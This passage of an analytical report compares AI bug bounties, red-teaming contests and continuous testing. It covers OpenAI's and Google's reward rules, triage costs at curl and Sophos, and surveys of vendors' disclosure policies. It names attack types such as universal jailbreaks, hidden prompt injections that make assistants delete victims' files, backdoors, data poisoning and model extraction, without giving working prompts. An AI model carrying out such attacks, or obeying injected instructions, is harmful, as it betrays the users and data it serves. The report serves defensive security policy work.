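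Duplicates are still a problem, because two universal jailbreaks may depend on the same idea. The supply of jailbreaks may also be endless. But the programme can be useful if OpenAI uses each discovery to make the next one harder to find. Microsoft's red team has the same modest goal of making attacks harder.

OpenAI doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000 when it made the programme permanent. It may have received too few reports at the old reward, or it may consider a jailbreak of a newer model more dangerous. The increase does not show whether anyone has ever collected the reward. The permanent programme addresses Barton-Cooper and Gleave's complaint about short-lived bounties. Testing of GPT-5.5 ended on 27 July 2026, but researchers can apply at any time to test GPT-5.6 and later models.

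OpenAI's announcement gives no reason for keeping the biology programme private, but two are obvious. A public offer of $50,000 would encourage thousands of strangers to ask for help with biological weapons, and OpenAI's monitors would have to distinguish bounty hunters from real attackers. Instead, applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and OpenAI decides whom to accept.

This reasoning does not justify the gap between the two programmes. A jailbreak that helps a criminal defraud pensioners also has victims outside the session, but it is out of scope for the public bounty and would earn nothing from the biology bounty. OpenAI says it periodically runs private campaigns on specific types of harm, so a researcher with such a jailbreak may have to wait for a campaign that covers fraud. A company can also accept jailbreak reports from the public without paying for them, as Anthropic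 does for cyberattacks.

### The dispute over non-disclosure agreements

Everyone who joins OpenAI's biology programme must sign a non-disclosure agreement. The main argument for this, that anyone who reads a universal jailbreak can use it, is strong. In ordinary software, publishing a vulnerability becomes less dangerous once most users have installed the patch. But a model trained to resist one jailbreak may still be vulnerable to a slightly different version, so there may be no date after which publication is clearly safe.

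The objection is that other developers, and the people who use their models, don't learn about the finding. Attacks on one company's model often work on others, as Dziemian and colleagues found for prompt injections. If biological jailbreaks transfer nearly as well, OpenAI could pay for a finding, protect its own model and leave a weaker competitor open to the same attack. The purchase would then do much less for public safety than one might expect from the reward.

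Google takes a different view of secrecy, which it sums up as "we buy bugs, not silence". To earn a reward, researchers must give Google reasonable notice and time to fix a problem, but Google does not try to control what they publish or how. It comments on drafts when researchers share them. This is a better default for most security bugs. However, Google announced the policy for a programme that excluded jailbreaks, so it had not had to decide whether a researcher should publish a universal jailbreak for biological weapons.

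Separating the prompts from the facts about the programme would resolve much of the dispute. OpenAI could keep every successful prompt secret and still publish how many people took part, how many universal jailbreaks they found and how long each fix took. Anthropic published such counts for its classifier contests. OpenAI could also share the prompts in confidence with other developers or government institutes, as Gray Swan did with its contest data.

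The terms of the agreement also matter, but OpenAI's announcement does not describe them. An agreement that lets researchers speak in general terms once a flaw is fixed, and warn other affected companies in private, would be easy to defend. One that forbids them from ever mentioning that they found a jailbreak would mainly protect OpenAI's reputation.

### How Google's red team shaped its bounty

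Google added generative AI to its bounty programme in October 2023. *Acting on our commitment to safe and secure AI* (Richardson and Hansen, 2023) mentions that Google took part in the mass hacking event at DEF CON that August, but does not trace any of the new rules to what happened there. It also cites the voluntary commitments that AI companies made at the White House that year, which included finding vulnerabilities in AI systems. These commitments explain why Google extended the programme when it did better than the DEF CON event does.

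The records show more clearly where the contents of the rules came from. Google (2023) says that its AI red team identified the tactics real attackers were most likely to use, and that the table of what qualifies for a reward incorporates lessons from the team's exercises.

| Type of attack | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt attacks | A hidden injection that changes a victim's account | A jailbreak in the user's own session |
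| Extraction of training data | Recovering sensitive, non-public text | Recovering public or harmless text |
| Manipulation of the model | A backdoor or poisoned training data, if the model's output changes a victim's account or data | The same attack without that effect |
| Misleading inputs | Reliably fooling a security control | A wrong answer with no realistic path to harm |
| Model theft | Extracting the exact design or weights of a confidential model | An approximate copy, or a model that is not confidential |

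This is good evidence that red teaming changed external policy, because Google published the rules after the exercises and credits them. Google also had staff who could apply lessons from red teaming to the bounty. In *Establishing Reward Criteria for Reporting Bugs in AI Products*, Crisp and Keller (2023) and two colleagues reproduce most of the table. One of those colleagues managed Google's bounty for abuse problems, also worked in red teaming, and believed that the two programmes had to work closely together. But Google does not link any row to a particular finding, so we can see that types of attack moved from the red team to the bounty, but not which tests led to this.

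Within each type, Google decides what to pay for based on who or what an attack could harm. It also excludes harmful uses of a model that are already possible with other tools. Anthropic applies the same test in its severity scale for cyberattack jailbreaks.

Google does not pay for issues it already knows about either. This is normal for a bounty, but it makes outside researchers depend on the red team in a second way. The more flaws the red team finds, the more often an outsider will spend a week on one and then learn that it was already on a Google list that outsiders cannot see.

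### What Google learned from the first year

Google received more than 140 reports about its generative AI products in the programme's first year. It found many of them hard to reproduce, even when the researcher supplied a good report and a clear video. Closely related models can respond differently to the same input. Google also adjusts its models over time, so a problem can disappear and later come back. It said it would look for ways to collect the technical details it needed without invading users' privacy.

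In 2025 Google changed its reporting rules to deal with this problem. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced a dedicated bounty for AI and told researchers to report harmful content through the feedback tool inside each product. That tool records the model version and the user's context, which the safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model. Because the 2025 rule addresses the problem from 2024, it is fairly strong evidence that experience with bounty reports changed Google's policy.

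Researchers' main request, for a wider scope that included jailbreaks, had less effect. Google said it would keep reviewing the question and give some researchers grants to study jailbreaks. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the 2025 rules still exclude jailbreaks, along with prompt injections and alignment issues. Google argues that a bounty should quickly reward reports of security and abuse problems and is the wrong format for content problems.

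Google had paid for some prompt injections since 2023, and it most likely still pays for those that cause certain harms, even though its 2025 rules exclude prompt injections. The rules cover attacks that change a victim's data or leak sensitive information without the user's approval, and an attacker might use a prompt injection to do either. Getting an assistant to obey a hidden instruction to change its writing style would earn nothing, but getting it to delete the victim's files could earn the top reward.

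That reward is $20,000 for an attack on a flagship product, such as Search, Gmail or the Gemini app, and $15,000 for a similar attack on a standard product, such as the coding agent Jules. Bonuses can bring the maximum to $30,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. A single panel now checks each report against both the abuse and security reward tables and pays the higher amount. This is fairer to researchers than OpenAI's arrangement, in which the reward may depend on which of two programmes handles the report.

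### One event and most of the money

Google's bounty programme received 140 AI reports in the first year, and about one in six led the product team to make a change. Google says this is similar to the rate across all its bounties, but the sample is small. The 95% Wilson interval is about 11% to 24%, so the true rate for AI could differ substantially from the overall rate. Google had paid out just over $50,000, or roughly $360 per report.

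In April 2025 Google invited researchers to Tokyo for its first live hacking event devoted to AI. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* reports more than 70 submissions and over $400,000 in rewards, which is about $5,700 per submission, or 16 times the first-year average. This ratio overstates the difference, because the first-year average includes reports that earned nothing. Dividing the first year's $50,000 among only the 23 or so reports that led to a change gives an average of about $2,100. The Tokyo average is still more than two and a half times as high. Google had chosen the participants, and they may have received better rates or easier access to the targets.

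By October 2025 Google had paid just over $430,000 for AI reports in the two years since the programme began. If this includes the Tokyo rewards, almost all of it came from that one event. (The figures do not quite fit, since the rewards from the first year and the Tokyo event already add up to at least $450,000. Google may have counted or dated some rewards differently.) A standing bounty can therefore get much of its output from a short contest, so its total is not good evidence that an open channel works better than an event.

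Payments then increased. heise online's *Google* (2026) reports that Google paid $890,000 for AI vulnerabilities in 2025, about 5% of the $17.1 million it paid through all its bounties. heise attributes $390,000 of this to the dedicated AI programme, which had existed for only three months. TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* (2026) gives $350,000 for the new programme, while SecurityWeek attributes the whole $890,000 to it. The three reports agree on the total, so the disagreement matters only for measuring the effect of the new rules. Any such measurement would also have to account for another live event, which Google held in Mexico City in October with AI among its targets.

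### Rejected reports, repair times and changed rules

OpenAI's total of 409 covers only the vulnerabilities it rewarded, so it does not show how many reports the company received, how many it wrongly rejected or how long repairs took. Google's first-year record is more useful because it includes the number of reports received, but it does not separate the other five-sixths into duplicates, mistakes, out-of-scope reports and real flaws that nobody repaired.

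Even the number of reports from Tokyo is unclear. Google says that participants filed more than 70 reports, while heise online describes 70 valid ones. If both are right, Google accepted nearly every report, which would be very unusual for any bounty. Google publishes clearer figures for its open-source bounty, which rewarded 62 of 192 reports in 2025. It could publish the same figures for AI without helping attackers.

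Neither company's published totals include repair times. OpenAI did publish how long it took to fix what CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, so it evidently can measure this. Median repair times for each level of severity would let researchers check whether bounty reports are handled as quickly.

It is hardest to find out whether a paid report changed a general rule. When Google says a product team mitigated a problem, the team might have blocked one phrase or redesigned how every assistant handles email. Neither company's totals separate these cases. OpenAI's safety bounty covers the kind of agent hijacking that CAISI demonstrated eight months earlier, but OpenAI does not credit CAISI's work for the scope. By 2026, any competent security team would have included agent hijacking.

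Hacktron's break-in may be an exception. If it led to the firm's later partnership with OpenAI, a single bounty report changed how OpenAI tests its systems. However, Zhang mentions the firm's bounty work only in general.

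## Costs and incentives of events, continuous testing and bounties

To find flaws, a company needs testers to search for them and staff to check the testers' reports. In 2026, checking them became so expensive that some bounty programs closed. Simple models can help explain when events, continuous testing and bounties are each worth their cost.

### The chance that somebody finds a flaw

If each tester finds a given flaw with probability p, and n testers search independently, the chance that at least one of them finds it is

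1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of 200 testers independently has a 1% chance of finding a flaw, the chance that at least one of them finds it is about 87%. This is the main argument for inviting a crowd. Adding another 200 testers would raise the chance only to about 98%.

The calculation fails if the testers share methods. Suppose all 200 use the same attack tool, which can detect only one flaw in ten. Each tester finds a detectable flaw 10% of the time and never finds the others. A tester's average chance of finding a flaw is still 1%, but the crowd's chance is only about 10%, because it finds nearly every flaw the tool can detect and none of the rest. Adding one tester with a different tool would help the company more than adding another 200 with the same one.

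In practice, bounty researchers find some of the same bugs. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) cites a study of a bounty platform where duplicate reports of valid bugs rose disproportionately when many researchers joined during the COVID-19 pandemic. Overlap may be greater now that so many researchers use the same few AI models.

The timing of testing also affects which flaws testers find and how soon. Suppose, for illustration, that a company can afford 200 tester-weeks in a 50-week year, and that each tester-week has a 1% chance of finding a given flaw. A one-week event with 200 testers has an 87% chance of finding a flaw that was there from the start. Four testers working all year would need about 17 weeks to reach a 50% chance. But if the company updates the model the week after the event, the event will miss any flaw the update introduces, while the four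 testers will have an 86% chance of finding such a flaw by the end of the year.

Frequent updates are also a problem for the four testers. If each version lasts only eight weeks, they have about a 28% chance of finding a flaw before the next version replaces it. A company that updates its model this often should concentrate its testing around each release and rerun old attacks between releases.

An open channel also helps with retesting, which contestants at an event have less reason to come back and do. Sophos' *Bug bounties in the Mythos era* describes a flaw that researchers reported in the security company's firewall in 2020. Sophos began sending out a fix the next day. Eleven days later the researchers reported a possible way around it, and Sophos released a second fix.

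### What a valid report costs

Let c be the cost of triaging one report, v the share of reports that are valid and r the average reward. Each valid report then costs

c ÷ v + r

Sophos has published a real figure for v, the share of reports that are valid. Since its public bounty opened in December 2017, it has paid for 1,343 vulnerabilities out of 7,091 submissions, or 18.9%. The rewards came to $599,695, an average of $447. If, for illustration, triage costs $100 per report, Sophos spends about $528 on triage for each vulnerability it pays for, which is more than the average reward. If the valid share fell to 5%, triage would cost $2,000 per valid report. The true valid share may be higher than 18.9%, because valid reports can go unpaid, for example if they are duplicates.

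The formula uses an average triage time, but actual times vary widely. Staff can close an absurd report in minutes, but Sophos's engineers once spent part of a weekend trying to reproduce a vivid one that turned out to be entirely made up.

Costs appear to be much higher at curl, a free tool for transferring data. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project and leads its development, estimates in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that each report occupies three or four people for 30 minutes to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total. By July 2025 only about 5% of that year's reports had proved genuine, so the team was spending 30 to 240 hours per real vulnerability. At an illustrative $100 an hour, that is at least $3,000, compared with an average reward of about $1,150 over the life of the bounty.

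Bounty hunters do not pay to have their reports checked. If an AI model can write a report for almost nothing, even a 1% chance of a $1,000 reward makes it worth submitting. An internal team has more reason to filter its findings, because false alarms waste its employer's time. OpenAI, for example, filtered out duplicates.

Automated testing still needs people to check the results. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that curl confirmed five of the 45 vulnerabilities reported by an AI scan, or 11%. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, so most of the scan's useful findings were not security issues. An engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits spent a week on curl in cooperation with OpenAI and found 22 issues. As of 12 June 2026, the curl team was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability, according to Stenberg's email of that date, *Daniel's week*.

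### Why a break in a contest looks so cheap

The 2025 Gray Swan challenge paid $171,800 in prizes for 62,000 breaks, an average of $2.77 per break. OpenAI's safety bounty pays up to $7,500 for one report. These figures don't establish that contests find flaws thousands of times more cheaply.

Many of the 62,000 breaks used the same trick, whereas a bounty normally pays only for the first report of a flaw. Dividing the prize money by the 968 combinations of model and forbidden behaviour gives $177 per combination, but the combinations also overlap. If, for illustration, the breaks exploited 100 distinct weaknesses, each weakness would have cost $1,718 in prizes.

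The prize fund was also fixed. If contestants had broken the models twice as often, the prize money per break would have halved and the sponsors would have paid the same total. In a bounty, twice as many valid reports means roughly twice the rewards. The $2.77 also leaves out the cost of running 1.8 million chats, building the scenarios and judging appeals.

For its top bounty reward, OpenAI wants a consistently reproducible problem and recommended remedies, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. A successful attack in a contest may have worked only once, on a simulated product, so the developer still has to do much of the work that a bounty hunter would have done.

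Neither price includes the time of unpaid participants. About 420 researchers took part in Sophos's bounty in 2025, but the company paid for just over 52 reports.

### What happened when curl stopped paying

Curl ran a bug bounty from April 2019 until 31 January 2026. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg writes that it led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid more than $100,000 in rewards. In earlier years over 15% of reports were genuine, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%. He blames AI-written "slop", worse work by humans, and reporters who argued for their findings without helping to improve the software.

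Curl also moved its reporting channel from HackerOne to GitHub, but found GitHub's tools inadequate and returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that slop was no longer a problem after the return, although reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate. A summary of *High-Quality Chaos* on another site puts the share of reports confirmed back at 15–16%.

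It is unclear whether the junk reports stopped because curl stopped paying bounties. Stenberg had suspected that money was a large part of the problem, but other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, had not seen a similar increase in reports, so money alone cannot explain why curl received so much junk. AI models were also improving quickly in early 2026, and some of the people who had sent junk may have started sending better reports.

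Stenberg had also worried that ending rewards would put off skilled researchers. That hardly seems to have happened. In the autumn he announced a release that would fix 22 vulnerabilities, including one the project rated high, a rating it had given only twice since 2021. But curl runs on billions of devices, and finding a flaw in it is good for a researcher's reputation. A small company's chatbot offers no such prestige, so the company might lose many more researchers if it stopped paying.

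Better reports did not reduce the workload either. By May curl was receiving more than one report a day, and in *The pressure* Stenberg described spending almost all his working days on them. When a higher share of reports is valid, each real vulnerability takes less work to find, but the total work still rises if there are enough reports. Each real vulnerability also needs a patch and a public advisory.

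### Google's pause and the new platform rules

In March 2026, Google began to require stronger proof in its open-source bounty programme because some AI-written reports described impossible attacks or trivial bugs, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026). On 1 October, it stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in that programme. Google blamed "a significant rise in automated submissions, the vast majority of which are not valid", according to Help Net Security's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026). It has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

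Some headlines overstate the pause. Google still accepts reports about the open-source programme's supply chain, such as attacks on how the software is built and distributed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* says that flaws closely linked to AI products go to Google's separate AI bounty. The pause is therefore evidence about the cost of checking software reports, but it does not show that Google's AI bounty has the same problem.

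The Internet Bug Bounty, which had funded curl's rewards, also paused new reports because of an influx of AI-assisted research, according to SecurityWeek. Intel suspended its bounty too, but has not confirmed that AI reports were the reason, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program*.

Bounty platforms, which host programmes for many companies, mostly tried to discourage bad reports, and Oyama and colleagues list several of the new rules. Bugcrowd, whose queue had grown by 334% in three weeks, said it would permanently ban people who submit low-effort reports in bulk. Immunefi limited new researchers to one report a day until they had earned a reward. GitHub, which runs its own bounty, required a working demonstration of every bug. The Node.js project went further and blocked newcomers with no track record.

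Cantina asks researchers for a deposit, which it keeps if the report is spam and returns if the report is honest but wrong. In theory, a small deposit could work well. If, for example, a careless report has a 1% chance of earning $1,000, its expected reward is $10, so a deposit of just over $10 would make it unprofitable. An honest researcher would lose nothing as long as the platform judged fairly. Stenberg rejected charging for reports at curl because international payments and refunds create work and a fee would keep out some people with real findings.

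Requiring proof can also cause problems. The security firm GitGuardian reported leaked private keys, but triagers refused to reward the reports because they wanted proof that would have required a real attack. Sophos accepts that programmes may have to let trusted researchers go further than before, but does not want this to put customers' data at risk.

### When anti-spam rules hurt the company they protect

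Oyama and colleagues use a game theory model to ask when such rules benefit a vendor, a company that runs a bounty on a platform. The model, which builds on an earlier one by Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, has four types of player: the vendor, expert researchers, less skilled researchers who find only minor bugs, and criminal attackers who want only severe ones. The platform's rules enter the model as "friction", a cost each expert must bear to take part.

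The vendor first announces its reward. Experts join until the expected gain from taking part only just covers the friction. Experts and attackers then decide how hard to search, and race to find each severe bug. If an expert wins, the vendor pays the reward, and if an attacker wins, the vendor suffers damage. With simpler symbols, the vendor's cost is

C = K(mAD + nEb) + βne

Here K is the chance that a severe bug remains when the software is released. Each of m attackers has a chance A of finding the bug first and doing damage D. Each of n experts puts in effort e and has a chance E of finding it first and earning the reward b. Triage costs β per unit of expert effort.

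Friction drives away experts but not attackers, who never submit reports. The remaining experts search harder, but not enough to make up for those who left. In the main example, more friction cuts the number of experts from about 26 to 9 and their total effort by about 60%. If triage is free, the vendor's cost rises by 1.18 units because attackers win more often. The vendor also saves about 5.6β on triage, so its cost changes by

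1.18 − 5.6β

The rules hurt the vendor when β is below about 0.21 and help when it is above. This threshold is higher when a breach does more damage, so the vendors that would lose the most from a breach are the most likely to be worse off under the rules.

This result assumes that the vendor leaves its reward unchanged. In the main example, a vendor that keeps adjusting its reward never gains from friction, because it could reduce the number of researchers more cheaply by paying less. The harm can also be hard for a platform to see, because each remaining expert wins more often when there are fewer rivals. Success per researcher then rises even as total protection falls.

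Oyama and colleagues offer vendors a practical test. A rule has helped if the savings on triage and rewards exceed the damage from one severe breach multiplied by the drop in valid severe reports. For instance, the rule has helped a hypothetical vendor that saves $50,000, receives two fewer valid severe reports and would lose $20,000 per breach. If a breach would instead cost $1 million, the test is inconclusive, because attackers might not find either of the unreported bugs.

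The threshold of 0.21 should not guide any real company, because the inputs are only examples and a company could not simply look up β. More seriously, as Oyama and colleagues acknowledge, the model contains no spam. It assumes that reports increase only with genuine searching, so it leaves out the main benefit of anti-spam rules. The model is a good argument that the rules have a hidden drawback, but it cannot show whether the rules of 2026 were worthwhile overall.

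The assumption that everyone races for the same bugs is also doubtful. In data from the research organisation RAND, the rate at which different people found the same vulnerability rose from under 1% over 90 days to about 40% over 14 years. Losing a researcher for a short period may therefore give attackers little extra opportunity. Some attackers may also use bounty platforms. In 2022 Sophos paid $20,000 for a report of a vulnerability that attackers had already exploited. Sophos could not prove a connection, but suspected that the same person might have used the flaw and sold it.

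### What the model leaves out about AI

In the model, a severe bug is no longer a problem once somebody finds it, because the vendor then patches it. But a reworded jailbreak may still work, so an AI company could pay for the same weakness several times and still suffer the damage. Triage also costs more when attacks are unreliable and have to be repeated, which makes strict rules more attractive to the company.

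Strict rules may be worse for the public than for the developer. Attacks often transfer between models, so a report to one developer can also protect people who use a competitor's product. A developer that considers only its own profit will ignore this benefit and may set rules that discourage too many researchers.

Oyama and colleagues prefer filters that remove bad reports without burdening good researchers. Sophos suggests automatically replaying each claimed attack on a clean copy of the product before anyone reads the report. This should suit AI products, since a program can try a prompt a hundred times. But the replay must use the version the researcher attacked, or it will reject real flaws.

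The table compares the three sources of findings. Entries marked "reasoning" have no direct measurement behind them.

| | Time-limited event | Continuous testing | Bug bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Deep but narrow: Gray Swan's 2025 challenge drew 1.8 million attempts on 44 behaviours | Broad: OpenAI's sprint covered over 100 service areas | Uneven: Sophos finds that some hunters prefer easy, minor bugs |
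| Speed | Fast until it closes: 62,000 breaks in about four weeks | Fast when staff are free: OpenAI closed 53 issues on the first day of its sprint | Variable: Sophos reproduced one report in under 14 hours, but OpenAI and Google publish no typical repair times |
| Cost | Prizes are fixed in advance, but judging and computing cost extra (reasoning) | High fixed cost: OpenAI's sprint occupied more than 250 people | Rises with the number of reports: Sophos handled about five submissions for each one it paid for |
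| Independence | Mixed: the UK AISI reviewed appeals, but developers helped pay for the challenge | Low: the developer chooses the targets and the testers (reasoning) | Mixed: outsiders do the testing, but the developer judges the reports (reasoning) |
| Secrecy | Partial: Gray Swan published totals and gave sponsors the full attacks | High: the developer decides what to publish (reasoning) | Depends on the terms: OpenAI's biology bounty requires a non-disclosure agreement, while curl aims to publish every report |
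| Fit with model updates | Poor: an event cannot test a version released after it closes (reasoning) | Good: Google DeepMind attacks past, current and upcoming models | Fair: researchers test the live product, but Google found that flaws could vanish and return as its models changed |

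## Surveys of vendors' disclosure policies and reporting forms

Researchers who find a flaw need somewhere to report it and some reason to think the company will accept the report. Two research groups have checked how often AI vendors provide either. A group at the University of Edinburgh read the disclosure policies of 264 vendors. A larger group compared 12 reporting systems and then built its own, FLARE-AI, partly because one flaw can affect several developers.

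### How the Edinburgh group read 264 vendors' policies

*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) takes its sample from nine product lists by the market research company Gartner, rather than relying on vendors' marketing, because many companies advertise AI that they hardly use. The lists range from model providers to coding assistants. Gartner's customers use them to choose products, and companies can challenge their exclusion, so the lists probably cover the major vendors well. They are less likely to include a small firm that has added a chatbot built on someone else's model. A preliminary look at such firms in the paper suggests that their policies do not yet address AI, so the figures for the whole industry are probably worse than those for the sample.

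The group looked for policies on bounty platforms, in web search results and in security.txt files, which websites use to publish a security contact. It then checked each company's own site. It found some kind of reporting channel at 168 companies. It may have missed a few others, but a researcher trying to report a flaw would probably have missed them too.

The group divided the policies into 15 possible elements, such as scope, rewards and safe harbour. It found 48 companies that mentioned AI and split what they wrote about it into 422 passages. Two researchers independently labelled the same 100 passages to test whether the labels were clear. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.816. The formula is

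κ = (p₀ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

where p₀ is the share of passages on which they agreed and pₑ is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. If chance alone would have produced 20% agreement, for example, they agreed on about 85%. One researcher then labelled the rest alone.

The group collected old versions of the 48 companies' policies from the Internet Archive and bounty platforms' change logs. It found 205 changes to AI-related terms at 46 companies between 2018 and August 2025.

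### Which flaws the policies cover

Of the 264 vendors, 96 (36%) had no reporting channel. About a quarter of those published a statement about security, so 27% of all vendors had neither. Bug bounties were run by 40% of vendors and unpaid disclosure programmes by 16%, while 21 vendors (8%) gave only an email address or similar contact. Only 8% of model providers lacked a channel, compared with 68% of data science and machine learning platforms, although outsiders may also find those platforms harder to attack.

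Only 18% of vendors mentioned AI risks in their disclosure policies. Of the policies that did, 67% offered a safe harbour, compared with 18% of the others, and 65% made a commitment about response times, compared with 31%. Companies with experienced security teams probably write better policies in general, so adding a paragraph on AI is unlikely to have caused these differences.

Piao and colleagues counted how often policies mentioned each type of flaw and whether they placed it in scope. These figures have much smaller denominators.

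| Type of flaw | Mentions | In scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| Breaking authorisation rules | 8 | 8 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Data poisoning | 7 | 6 | 86% |
| Prompt injection | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 22 | 10 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 11 | 3 | 27% |
| Hallucination (made-up answers) | 7 | 1 | 14% |

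At most ten of the 264 vendors, about 4%, list prompt injection as in scope, so the 71% figure is not the share of all vendors that accept it. The paper's introduction gives 17% for hallucination, but one in seven is 14%, and one more acceptance would double that 14%. The exact percentages matter less than the large gap between the top and bottom of the table.

Vendors nearly always accept reports of a flaw when their policy describes it by its effect on a system, such as one customer reading another's data. They are much less likely to accept them when the policy describes the flaw as a technique, such as jailbreaking, or as a kind of bad output. A researcher whose jailbreak opens another customer's files is therefore better off reporting unauthorised access and mentioning the jailbreak as the method.

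Eight vendors excluded certain AI flaws because they saw no clear effect on security, and seven because the model was behaving as expected. Five objected that such flaws were hard to reproduce, four accepted the risk as low, and two said they could not patch them.

The study appeared at USENIX Security in 2026 under another title, *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, a quotation from Google. Piao and colleagues present the line as a reason for leaving harmful content out of scope, but Google uses it in its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* to explain why abuse needs different treatment from a security hole. Google defines an abuse risk as a product feature that can cause unexpected damage when someone misuses it. Removing the feature is often the wrong answer, so Google wants protections against misuse on a large scale. Under the same rules, it accepts reports of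 abuse risks in any service that its main bounty covers. The quotation therefore supports running a separate programme more than refusing reports.

### Three kinds of vendor, and what they pay

Piao and colleagues call 46 vendors "proactive" because their policies help researchers report AI flaws. Nine, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, explain in some detail what they accept, and several provide testing guides or separate severity ratings. Another 29, including Apple, Amazon and Nvidia, mostly add AI products or attacks to their existing lists without much explanation. The other eight direct reports of AI problems to a separate form or email address and offer no reward for them. OpenAI was in this group when the researchers collected their data.

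They call 115 vendors "silent" because their policies do not address AI. Of these, 49 use a bounty platform whose submission form has categories for AI flaws, so a researcher can file a report but cannot tell whether the vendor will accept it. A vendor with a silent policy may still fix an AI flaw. For example, the maker of the coding tool Cursor fixed a prompt injection flaw that let attackers run their own code, although its policy doesn't mention AI vulnerabilities.

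The remaining 103 are "restrictive", which is a misleading name for most of them. Only seven explicitly reject AI reports, and one of those, the bank Nubank, describes its exclusion as temporary. The other 96 are the vendors with no channel at all. A start-up that has never written a policy has not decided to turn away AI researchers, and publishing an email address might be enough to solve its problem. (The counts do not quite match. The seven and the 46 proactive vendors add up to 53, but the group counted only 48 companies that mention AI.)

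Only 33 of the 264 vendors, or one in eight, told researchers in advance what an AI flaw might earn. Twenty of these used the same reward table for AI and ordinary flaws. Nine paid more for AI flaws than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, often because they considered their AI products core assets, and four paid less. No vendor's top reward was higher for AI flaws than for ordinary ones.

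### The lag behind research and incidents

Researchers published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor put such attacks explicitly in scope until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. More generally, 70% of the AI mentions in policies date from 2023 and 2024, compared with 45% of the recorded AI incidents and 46% of the academic security papers. Press reports of AI incidents go back to at least 2012, but the earliest policy to mention AI was Tripadvisor's in December 2018, which excluded the company's AI product from its bounty.

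Policies clearly changed late, but vendors may still have dealt with the flaws promptly. As Piao and colleagues acknowledge, a vendor might have accepted reports of model extraction under its general terms or found such weaknesses in its own tests. Academics also publish attacks on systems that hardly anyone uses yet, so a fairer measure of the delay would start when a vendor first sold a product that the attack could harm.

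The lag seems much shorter for prompt injection, but the earliest evidence is doubtful. The study reports that the software company Asana addressed prompt injection in 2020, giving the month as June in one place and March in another. Both dates are hard to believe because they fall more than two years before ChatGPT's release made such attacks widely known. A misdated archived page seems more likely. Even without Asana, the lag could be short, since seven companies updated their AI terms in 2023 and at least twenty did in 2024.

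The problems that the policies cover also differ from those in the incidents. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation account for 41% of the roughly 320 incidents that involved the vendors in the study, but only 5% of vendors accept reports of such problems. The incident database relies heavily on news coverage, so it probably includes too many outrageous chatbot replies and too few security holes that companies quietly fixed. This makes 41% a poor estimate of these three problems' share of all harm. Piao and colleagues want vendors to track bad content and share enough data for outsiders to study it, but do not ask them to pay for reports of it, which is a reasonable compromise.

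### What 12 reporting forms ask for

A vendor's form can make reporting difficult even when its policy is clear. Longpre and colleagues examined 12 forms from three developers (Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which has two), security organisations, incident databases and others. One is an OECD framework that some governments use internally and the public cannot fill in. The researchers also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025, including red teamers, who tried early versions of FLARE-AI by reporting flaws they had found.

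The group identified five problems. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, and even fewer knew about bodies such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which helps vendors handle vulnerabilities. Researchers who find a form may still not know whether they can stay anonymous or publish their finding. Of the 12 systems, three allow anonymity and nine allow publication.

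The forms also differ in what they accept, with one taking only vulnerabilities and another only incidents. Their categories of harm do not match either, so a researcher has to reclassify the same flaw for each recipient.

The forms also vary in length, from seven fields on one of OpenAI's to 53 on the one run by MITRE, an American non-profit. People who report flaws told Longpre and colleagues that they wanted short forms, while those who receive the reports wanted more detail. Longer forms can still omit important questions. Recipients said they urgently need to know whether a flaw is already public, but only CERT/CC and Google ask.

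The fourth problem is coordination. Eight of the 12 systems, including forms run by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have procedures for sharing reports or coordinating with other bodies, but that doesn't mean the procedures are used. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged an information-sharing agreement among members including these three developers. They want the forum to publish how much its members use the agreement.

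Some evidence is illegal to possess. If an image model produces sexual images of children, a researcher who saves one to prove it may be committing a crime. Only one of the 12 forms, from the AI Incident Database, gives guidance on this, although Google has a separate form for illegal content.

### How FLARE-AI classifies and sends a report

FLARE-AI accepts reports of any kind of AI flaw and starts with three yes-or-no questions. One asks whether the report involves child sexual abuse material, and if it does, the form stops and directs the user to the proper authorities. The other two ask whether harm has already occurred and whether someone with bad intentions could use the flaw. The answers determine the type of report.

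| | No harm yet | Harm has occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Someone could misuse the flaw | Vulnerability | Security incident |
| No likely misuse | Hazard | Real-world incident |

The form's later questions depend on earlier answers. Reporters must fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30. The form suggests recipients based on the affected systems and produces a file that other organisations' software can read. Reporters can download the file and send it themselves, or have FLARE-AI send it. They can also leave out their contact details, but then the developer cannot ask them for help if it fails to reproduce the problem.

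FLARE-AI does not store reports by default, which makes it a less attractive target for anyone trying to steal information about unpatched flaws. However, it also means FLARE-AI cannot show how many reports a developer received or how many it ignored.

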